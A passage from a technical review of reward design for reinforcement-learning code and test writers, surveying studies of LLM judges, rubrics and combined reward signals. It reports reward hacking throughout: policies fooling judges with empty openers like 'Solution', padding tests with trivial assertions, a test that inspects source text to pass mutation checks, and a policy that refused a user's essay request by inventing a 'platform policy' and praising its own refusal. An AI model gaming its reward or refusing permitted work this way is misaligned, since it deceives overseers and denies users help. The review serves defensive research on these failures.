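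Format means that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of unit tests that the code passes. The quality score comes from static analysers that look for problems such as unused code, missing documentation, weak cryptography and overly broad exception handling. Each problem adds between 0.5 and 10 to a total W, depending on its severity, and the score is

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W).

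With no problems the score is 1, and a single problem of medium severity (2.5) lowers it to 0.29.

*Results on held-out problems, training without the quality score → training with it.*

| Model | Quality | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators unlabelled pairs of answers from the two Qwen models, in random order. The annotators preferred the answer from the model trained with the quality score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one published example, that model left out an unused import, added type information and handled empty input at the start. This is good evidence that a static score can improve code in ways that people notice, even though the model was trained directly on that score.

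Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's correctness fell by almost nine points. The reward formula may put weak models at risk. If the analysers reported no problems in an empty code block, it would earn 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality, or 0.70 in total. The trained Qwen model averaged 0.785, so it would lose reward by writing nothing, but OLMo averaged only 0.631 and would gain. OLMo hadn't collapsed, since it still passed about a fifth of the tests, and a drop in one small model could have other causes. Still, the possible incentive to write nothing is the same as for test writers on hard functions, where an empty test can earn more than a real attempt.

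Kadam's experimental results are less favourable to static rewards than those of Robeyns and Aitchison. One experiment used GRPO to train two versions of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to write code that passed its tests and triggered no warnings from the analysers. The trained and untrained models then each wrote four answers per problem, and a program picked one using the public tests and the analysers. Training reduced maintainability problems from 19.2 to 12.9 per thousand lines in one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 in the other. Kadam also compared the trained and untrained models on four measures that the analysers don't compute: the complexity of the code, an LLM judge's score and two security benchmarks that run the code. In seven of the eight comparisons, the difference was within the margin of error.

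The two studies can both be right. Robeyns and Aitchison compared single answers from models with one to three billion parameters, which had a lot of visible untidiness to remove. Kadam used larger models and a tougher baseline, because picking the cleanest of four answers had already removed many of the problems. But Kadam's study is a warning that a better analyser score, when that score is part of the reward, doesn't imply an improvement in anything else, even if the reward also requires correct behaviour.

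These results apply only partly to models that write tests. Both studies used unit tests as an independent check on a program's behaviour. RLSQM had no such check, so its reward was closer to the quality-only version that led to empty code. If a trainer adds RLSQM's properties to a mutation score, the mutation score takes the place of the unit tests. The work on ordinary code suggests that the static properties would then mostly make the tests tidier, and that getting the tests to catch faults would depend on the mutation score.

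### Why counting assertions is worse than checking for one

RLSQM checks only whether a test contains an assertion, so a test with one assertion earns as much as a test with twenty. Because of the correlation Zhang and Mesbah found, a trainer might instead give a point for every assertion. B would then earn 2 points and E, which kills every mutant, would earn 3. But adding two lines to B that assert a fee isn't `None` would raise its score to 4, above E's. The policy can keep adding such lines for as long as it has room, and each one is easier to write than an assertion that requires working out another fee.

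RLSQM's rule against duplicates wouldn't prevent this, because it detects only identical assertions on consecutive lines. The policy could alternate between two assertions or change the input each time, from `shipping(1)` to `shipping(2)` and so on.

If the reward counts assertions, also requiring the test to pass strengthens the incentive to avoid specific expected values, even though the requirement is meant to keep out wrong ones. Suppose the policy gets each expected value right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a test earns one point per assertion if all of them pass. A test with ten specific expected values passes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so it earns about 3.5 points on average. A test with ten assertions that a fee isn't `None` always passes and earns 10 points.

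Similarly, in human-preference training, a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvements from a learned reward, according to work by Singhal and colleagues that Kadam cites. Counting faults instead favors shorter code, because longer code has more places for a fault. Robeyns and Aitchison's models wrote shorter code on average when the reward included the quality score. A penalty for every smell in a test would likewise reward deleting lines.

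A cap on the assertion count, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, limits padding. Up to the cap, a trivial assertion can still add as much as a useful one unless the reward scores them differently.

The yes-or-no check avoids padding, but it soon provides little training signal because most tests pass it. The best RLSQM model included an assertion in 96.5% of its tests. At that rate, if the tests are independent, about three quarters of eight-test GRPO groups would have an assertion in every test, and the check would have no effect on the advantages in those groups.

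## Do LLM judges hold up when a model is trained against them?

When every test in a group passes the static checks, an LLM judge can still rank D above B. But a judge that grades 90% of a fixed sample correctly may be wrong much more often after a few hundred training steps, because training makes the policy write more of the tests that the judge wrongly accepts.

Researchers have mostly studied this question with models that answer questions in maths, medicine and science, or that follow general instructions. MONA trained a test writer on a judge's ratings, but did not study how long such a judge stays reliable. Most of the evidence on test writing is therefore indirect.

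### The judge that accepted "Solution"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the answer. Few judging tasks are easier, yet the policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge marked as correct.

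The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a colon and a single blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table also shows how well some of the judges agreed with people on 500 real attempts at the questions. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

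*False positives on ten empty answers, and agreement with people on real ones.*

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
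| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, with the repair) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. A sample of real attempts can't reveal this flaw, because answering a maths question with just a colon is rare until training rewards it.

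To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary answers, since a model trained on those alone was already down to 1.1%. The truncated solutions mainly fixed the worst cases. None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so the repair generalises to similar strings. But the test strings were fixed, and a policy trained against the repaired judge could search for others.

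Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked better for maths than for general reasoning. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes was unreliable. It lowered the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

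### Rubric scores that rise while quality stalls

A rubric ought to be harder to satisfy with an empty phrase, because it asks about many specific points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge gave a yes or no on every criterion, and the reward was

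reward = (weight of the criteria judged satisfied) ÷ (total weight).

One study compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the study took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected.

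*Credit that the panel rejected, by training judge.*

| Training judge | Subject | Share of all criteria wrongly credited, before training | Share of newly credited criteria rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

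The two percentage columns have different denominators, but they show why a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it holds up during training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten on the starting model's answers. By the end of training, the panel judged about two thirds of the policy's newly gained credit to be wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could shift, but two larger policies showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

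Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake, each with an obvious equivalent in tests. A rubric for `shipping` might include the criterion "checks that an order of exactly 50 pays nothing".

*Kinds of judging error, with constructed examples for `shipping`.*

| Error | Share | A test that could get credit in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts, and the answer meets only some | 36.0% | Calls `shipping(50)`, but asserts only that the result is not `None` |
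| The judge fills in something the answer never states | 34.6% | Has "boundary" in its name, but only tries an order of 60 |
| The answer is on the right topic but wrong in the specifics | 29.4% | Asserts that `shipping(51)` is 0 |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

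The rubrics were a problem even when the grading was accurate. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Even if the models favor short answers, that wouldn't explain the loss in correctness.

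The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to include more. A checklist of behaviours for a test suite, like those Tabassum and colleagues wrote for student projects, has the same bias because every entry is something to add.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-OSS-120B, their gold judge, gave on general user requests. Some of these smaller judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained a policy with each judge's scores as the reward.

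*Fine-tuned judges and what happened to the policies trained against them.*

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (0–100 scale) | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | The same hacking pattern |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | The same hacking pattern |
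| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe hacking |

Here too, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed samples poorly predicts how well it works in training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only one of them produced a model that the gold judge scored highly. The 14-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge more closely than either, and models trained against them still hacked them. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline in the gold judge's scores.

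These numbers make the reasoning judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning look more successful than it was. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 outputs from the trained Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it consistently used the same trick. Asked for an essay on personal habits, for example, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave the outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt several times to target the trick.

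The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Checking one LLM judge with another is less reliable when the two share flaws. If the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, something has gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting a flaw that both judges share. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of models from three companies, which protects better against this than a single gold judge, but they acknowledge that the panel could share flaws with the training judges.

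### Which loophole a policy finds first

Every judge has some flaws, so it would help to know in advance which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a bad output only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate,

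where propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern. Exposure is thus the number of rewarded bad responses to expect per training step.

Their runs used 256 responses per step. One judge they considered, Qwen3.8-27B, accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 1.5% of maths problems. The highest rate at which they had measured a model producing that string, or another the judge sometimes accepts, was 4.4%. At that rate, the exposure (the expected number of rewarded responses per step) is 256 × 0.044 × 0.015 ≈ 0.17, or about one every six steps, so they decided it wasn't worth training against that judge. The smaller R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepts the same string on 61% of problems, which gives an exposure of about 6.9 at the same rate. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

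To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues had to make bad outputs more common, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting model, a small Qwen2.5, matched any of the 14 patterns they were tracking. Even with a judge that accepted everything, exposure would have been under 0.03. They fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns occasionally, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's false-positive rate alone identified the right one in six of those runs, and ranking by propensity alone did so in two. In six further runs, the researchers chose patterns so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and exposure predicted correctly every time.

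The evidence comes from one small policy with planted patterns, so the threshold of 1.92 probably won't transfer to other set-ups. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into producing its openers in an ordinary training run, so a pattern that is rare at the start isn't necessarily safe.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, for a reason that follows from GRPO. In a group of eight responses, if a share q earns the reward and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded response gets an advantage of

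√( 7(1 − q) ÷ 8q ).

When q is 20%, about the judges' acceptance rate on hard problems, the advantage is about 1.9. When q is 65%, which is typical of easy problems, the advantage is about 0.7. One accepted trick therefore changes the policy much more when most honest attempts fail.

The judge also has to accept a pattern more often than the policy's other responses, or training will discourage it. In several runs, after one pattern had taken over, another that the judge accepted even more often replaced it. An audit of exposure can therefore help predict the first loophole, but it can't reliably predict the next.

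Some features of an answer can also spread because they tend to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus so they could see when the policy began optimizing for the feature, which it did in six of eight runs.

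The table compares when the hacking started with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

*When a policy began to exploit a planted bias.*

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
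| A particular format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The trend is clear, though it comes from only six runs. Models exploited features that went with good answers within about 120 steps, but took more than 450 to exploit self-praise. Self-praise did the most damage once it started. The instruction-following score on a separate benchmark fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias, whereas it rose to 33.3 after training without any bias.

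There is less evidence from code, but the same factors seem to matter. Lyu and colleagues report that in CATCH, a 2026 testbed for training models on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, the timing of hacking depends on the model's initial propensity to hack and on how hard it is to earn the reward.

### How much the defences help

Rubric dropout is the defence that adds the least computation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. All the responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO's comparison between them stays fair. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

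The training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the gold judge's score rose until around step 200 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising.

*Gold judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy, in percent.*

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
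| ResearchQA (science) | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |

The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is the largest in the paper. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest gain was three points, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Each setting was run only once, but the gains appeared in both subjects and at most model sizes.

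Stopping early would have helped more. The policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, ten points above the late average with dropout. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the training judge's score gives no warning and the gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

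gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks for without being prompted. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the reward was still rising at or near the end of training.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, the model can still raise its reward by exploiting whichever remains. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the gold judge's score further at every model size. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most did worse than no intervention, averaging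 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training, compared with 28.2.

Repairs to the rubric or the judge's instructions have a weaker record. Giving Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge the gold judge's rubrics made it more accurate but didn't prevent hacking. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for what an answer should avoid, which fits their diagnosis, but they leave testing this to future work. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern with a fixed rule in two runs, the first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later and used a different pattern.

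It may be easier to catch hacking in progress. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches the training logs, compares early outputs with late ones, and looks for a habit that has become more common in high-scoring answers. It has access to the rubric and the training scores but not to which bias the researchers planted. Across six runs with hacking, its best version estimated when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of them. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

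### What should carry over to tests

Models already write many weak tests, as the RLSQM and VibeCheck results showed, so a test-writing policy doesn't have to learn to produce them the way a maths policy has to learn that it can answer with a colon. Because weak tests are already so common, the outcome depends mainly on whether the judge accepts them more often than the policy's other tests.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 30% of tests like B, which only asserts that a fee isn't `None`. If it accepts 70% of the policy's tests overall, training discourages B. On a hard function, the policy may get most expected values wrong, and a competent judge might accept only 20% of its tests. B is then accepted more often than average, so training reinforces it. A judge that is better at catching wrong values therefore also has to be better at rejecting tests that avoid stating a value.

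Test code also contains a lot of text that can influence a judge and has no effect when the test runs. Here is test C again with a better presentation:

```
def test_free_delivery_starts_at_exactly_50():
    """Boundary check: an order of exactly 50 pays nothing."""
    fee = shipping(50)
    assert fee == shipping(50)
```

The test kills none of the five mutants. But its name and docstring describe exactly what the rubric requires, and a judge that fills in unstated content could give the test credit for it. Good tests probably have careful names and comments more often than bad ones do, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the policy soonest exploited the features that went with good work. Using RLSQM's analyser to reward comments and descriptive names as well would add to the problem.

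Before the judge sees the test, a trainer can remove much of this text by using a parser to delete comments and docstrings and replace the test's name with a neutral one. This doesn't change what the test checks. The policy could still put claims in variable names or assertion messages, so those need the same treatment. The judge could then no longer assess readability, which would need a separate score. Nobody seems to have tried this in training, though Zhao and colleagues reduced false positives in a similar way, by leaving out the question.

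Running the tests can also settle many questions that a judge would otherwise have to guess at. If the mutant that changes `>=` to `>` survives, the suite doesn't check an order of exactly 50, even if its docstring describes that check. The trainer can record which assertions ran and which mutants were killed, and give the judge that record. The record should come from the trainer's own tools and exclude anything the test prints, since a policy can also praise its own work in printed text.

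Researchers training a model to write tests can also keep a set of real bugs out of training and count how many the model's tests detect. Liu and colleagues had no such measure. Their gold judge was a language model reading text, and the policy learned to write text that got undeserved high scores from it. If a policy had learned only to get high scores from the judge, its tests would detect few of the held-out bugs.

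Execution results could also mislead a judge. A judge that reads only test F might notice that the test never checks a fee, but one that also sees F's perfect mutation score might trust the score instead.

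## Does the way the signals are combined decide whether they can be gamed?

Suppose a judge gives test F a 0. F still has a perfect mutation score, so the trainer has to decide what to do when two signals disagree. The usual answer is to add them up:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

where each s is a signal and each w is its weight. The main alternative is a gate, which pays one signal only if another reaches a threshold t:

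reward = s₁ if s₂ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Masud and colleagues found in their survey that fixed weighted sums are common and explicit alternatives are rare. They advise against sums in which an easy score can make up for a failed run, and recommend gating or filtering instead. They base this advice on a review of other people's systems, not on experiments. A few designs rank outputs against each other. One is the size bonus of Huang and colleagues, which can still favour an empty test suite on hard functions.

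### The shipping tests under a sum and a gate

For the six `shipping` tests, how the signals are combined makes no difference at first. If the trainer adds an assertion check to the coverage reward, A scores one point below the other five tests. If it gives the coverage reward only to tests with an assertion, A gets 0 and the others get 1. The gap is one point in both cases, so the advantages are the same, and B to F stay tied.

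Adding the mutation score breaks most of the tie. The sum becomes 1 for A, 2 for B and C, 2.6 for D, and 3 for E and F. If the assertion check gates both coverage and mutation score, every test gets one point less than it does with the sum, so the advantages are again the same under both methods.

The two methods give different results when a useful test fails a form check. Test G is D rewritten as a loop over its two order totals. It kills the same three mutants but loses one of RLSQM's four points because it contains a loop. The table compares three ways of combining the mutation score with those points.

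*Constructed for illustration: mutation score and RLSQM's form points, combined in three ways.*

| Test | Mutation score | Form points | Sum of the two | Mutation score, paid only with all 4 form points | Sum of the two, paid only if a mutant dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: results are not `None` | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: results equal themselves | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
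| D: two correct fees | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| E: three correct fees | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| F: source text unchanged | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| G: D as a loop | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Under the plain sum, B outranks G, although B can't detect a wrong fee and G can. This happens whenever a form point is worth more than 0.6.

Gating on form lowers G's reward to that of an empty test. A form gate is therefore only safe for properties that nearly every good test has, such as calling the focal method. Gating on the mutants gives G a much higher reward than B, because a test gets no reward for tidiness unless it catches a fault.

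The weights still matter for tests that get through the gate. A tidy test that only asserts a fee of 5 for an order of 10 kills two mutants and earns a reward of 4.4, while test E written as a loop kills all five and earns only 4. Zhu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving their assertion score a very small weight.

### Getting rid of test F

F ties with E in every column. To catch F, a trainer could ban code that opens a source file or inspects a function's text. The trainer could also run each test on a copy of the program with a variable renamed and reject any test that fails, since renaming doesn't change behaviour. A judge could spot F without a specific rule, but this only helps if its verdict has enough weight in the reward.

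Suppose the judge gives D and E a 1 and the other four original tests a 0, and its score counts half as much as the mutation score. The rewards are then 1.1 for D, 1.5 for E, 1 for F, and 0 for A, B and C. The average is 0.6, so F has an advantage of +0.4. Training reinforces F even though the judge correctly rejected it.

F's advantage is negative only if the judge's weight exceeds 1.7. But a test that fools the judge would then earn more than 1.7 without killing any mutants, so training would strongly favor the kinds of judge exploits seen in other kinds of training.

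If the judge gates the mutation score instead, F earns nothing and its advantage is −0.27. A test that fools the judge but kills no mutants also earns nothing. The best argument for a gate is that the policy has to get past both signals with the same test. But a gate also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge wrongly rejects E, E gets no reward, whereas the sum would still give it the point for killing the mutants.

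### When every test fails the gate

GRPO learns nothing from a group of tests that all fail the gate. If each test independently has a 5% chance of passing the gate, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight. At 20%, it happens in about 17%. A gate that requires an assertion would rarely cause this problem, since even base Codex included one in most of its tests. A gate that requires the test to kill a mutant could block learning on hard functions.

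Adding the signals together still gives different rewards within those groups, but the differences come only from the points for form. Training then pushes the model towards tidier tests that catch nothing, which may be worse than no learning.

Starting with easier problems can make a strict gate workable. *TestSmith* trains a Qwen3-8B test writer with GRPO in three stages: single functions with changed operators, single functions with bugs written by an LLM, and repository tasks with several files. According to the paper, without this progression, sparse rewards prevent learning in complex settings. On 500 held-out problems, training raised the mutation score from 74.99% to 100%.

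Another way is to use a gate that is easier to pass. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained models to write programs, not tests. The models were diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. On hard problems, the execution reward stayed near zero even with ten attempts per prompt. They tried replacing it with a score from Pylint, a static checker for Python:

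reward = Pylint score ÷ 10 if the code parses, and 0 otherwise.

The gate is there because Pylint is unreliable on code that doesn't parse. It doesn't check whether the program is right, so tidy code that solves nothing can earn the full reward. Even so, one of the two models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems after training on the Pylint reward, compared with 53.9% after training on execution. (A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.)

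Most of this gain may have little to do with Pylint, because a reward that only required the answer to contain some code reached 65.2%. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the execution reward worked badly on those problems. For the other model, Dream-Coder, Pylint's advantage over execution was under two points on HumanEval.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried several sums of execution and static scores. On problems of medium difficulty, sums gave the best results on two of the three benchmarks. On hard problems, the sums didn't consistently improve results on the hardest benchmark, and some made the model write longer programs that were no more accurate.

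### Lowering a weight compared with adding a gate

The closest experiment to a direct comparison of weights and gates comes from maths. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem, just as adding an assertion is easier than working out the right expected value. With equal weights, the models quickly maximised the length reward, and accuracy fell early in training.

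Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses ran over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then tried a gate that gave the length point only to correct answers. The table shows how this affected accuracy with ordinary GRPO and with their method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately.

*Accuracy in percent, length point for any short answer → only for correct short answers.*

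| Benchmark | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.1 → 93.2 | 93.9 → 93.9 |
| AIME | 50.2 → 53.3 | 53.1 → 57.7 |
| AMC | 83.8 → 82.9 | 84.0 → 85.9 |
| Minerva | 53.2 → 53.2 | 53.8 → 53.4 |
| Olympiad | 60.2 → 59.1 | 59.7 → 60.8 |

The gate alone was not much of an improvement. With GRPO, accuracy rose on one benchmark and fell on three. With GDPO, it rose on three, but the largest gain was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

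The gate also weakened the incentive to keep responses short. On AIME, the share of responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. A model rewarded for tidiness only when its tests kill a mutant would probably write untidier tests too, which may be acceptable if catching faults is the priority.

### Normalising each signal separately

GDPO is meant to fix a problem with how GRPO handles sums. Suppose a group has two outputs and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If one output earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better output earns both points, the advantages are exactly the same. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so satisfying both gives ±1.41 instead. (It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.)

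*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish outputs whose weighted rewards add up to the same total. For example, a tidy test that kills no mutants and an untidy one that kills them all could both total 1, and would then get the same advantage. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, adds that a reward with a large variance can dominate the sum even when the designer gives the others substantial weight.

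Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools and got better results when they normalised the rewards separately. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, which uses separate normalisation, and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

But normalising each signal separately doesn't stop an easy signal from cancelling a more important one. Suppose a group has seven tests like B and one like G, and form scores 1 if a test has all four of RLSQM's properties and 0 otherwise. G is the only test that fails on form, which contributes about −2.5 to its advantage. It is also the only test that kills a mutant, which contributes about +2.5. With equal weights the two cancel, and the same happens for each B, so the policy learns nothing from the one test that found a fault. A plain sum would be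 worse, since B's reward would be 1 and G's 0.6. Rewarding form only when a test kills a mutant would give G a clear advantage.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the general objection that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

### What happened when RLSQM combined its rewards

RLSQM is the most direct experiment on combining static signals to train a model to write tests. Steenhoek and colleagues tried every combination of two, three and four properties. Each combined reward adds up the rewards for the individual properties, but only if the test's syntax is valid.

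*Share of tests with each property, in percent, for some of RLSQM's reward combinations.*

| Properties rewarded | Contains an assertion | Calls the focal method | Duplicate assertion | Conditional or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (best result) | 92.8 | 90.9 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| Focal call; no conditionals | 96.5 | 90.8 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Assertion; focal call; no conditionals | 88.0 | 76.1 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
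| Focal call; no duplicates; no conditionals | 92.9 | 92.8 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| All four | 89.8 | 84.7 | 1.19 | 0.21 |

When the reward combined two properties, 6 of the 12 targeted measures improved compared with rewarding the same property alone. With three properties, 4 of 9 improved. Some of these changes are tiny. With all four properties, only duplicate assertions improved, and several smaller combinations did better overall.

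The strangest result is that adding a reward for assertions to the best pair (third row) reduced the share of tests with an assertion from 96.5% to 88.0%, while focal calls fell from 90.8% to 76.1%. Adding a fourth property then recovered part of the loss, whereas the four-property model should have done worst if extra properties simply made the task harder.

Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that some properties conflict or depend on each other, and that the wider range of possible rewards, from −1 to 4, let the policy settle for a fairly high score without exploring further. Both explanations are plausible, but the team reports no repeated runs, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the results. Each combination also had its own learned reward model, so a poor result could come from that model. The team tuned the training settings on single-property rewards, which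 may have put the combinations at a disadvantage.

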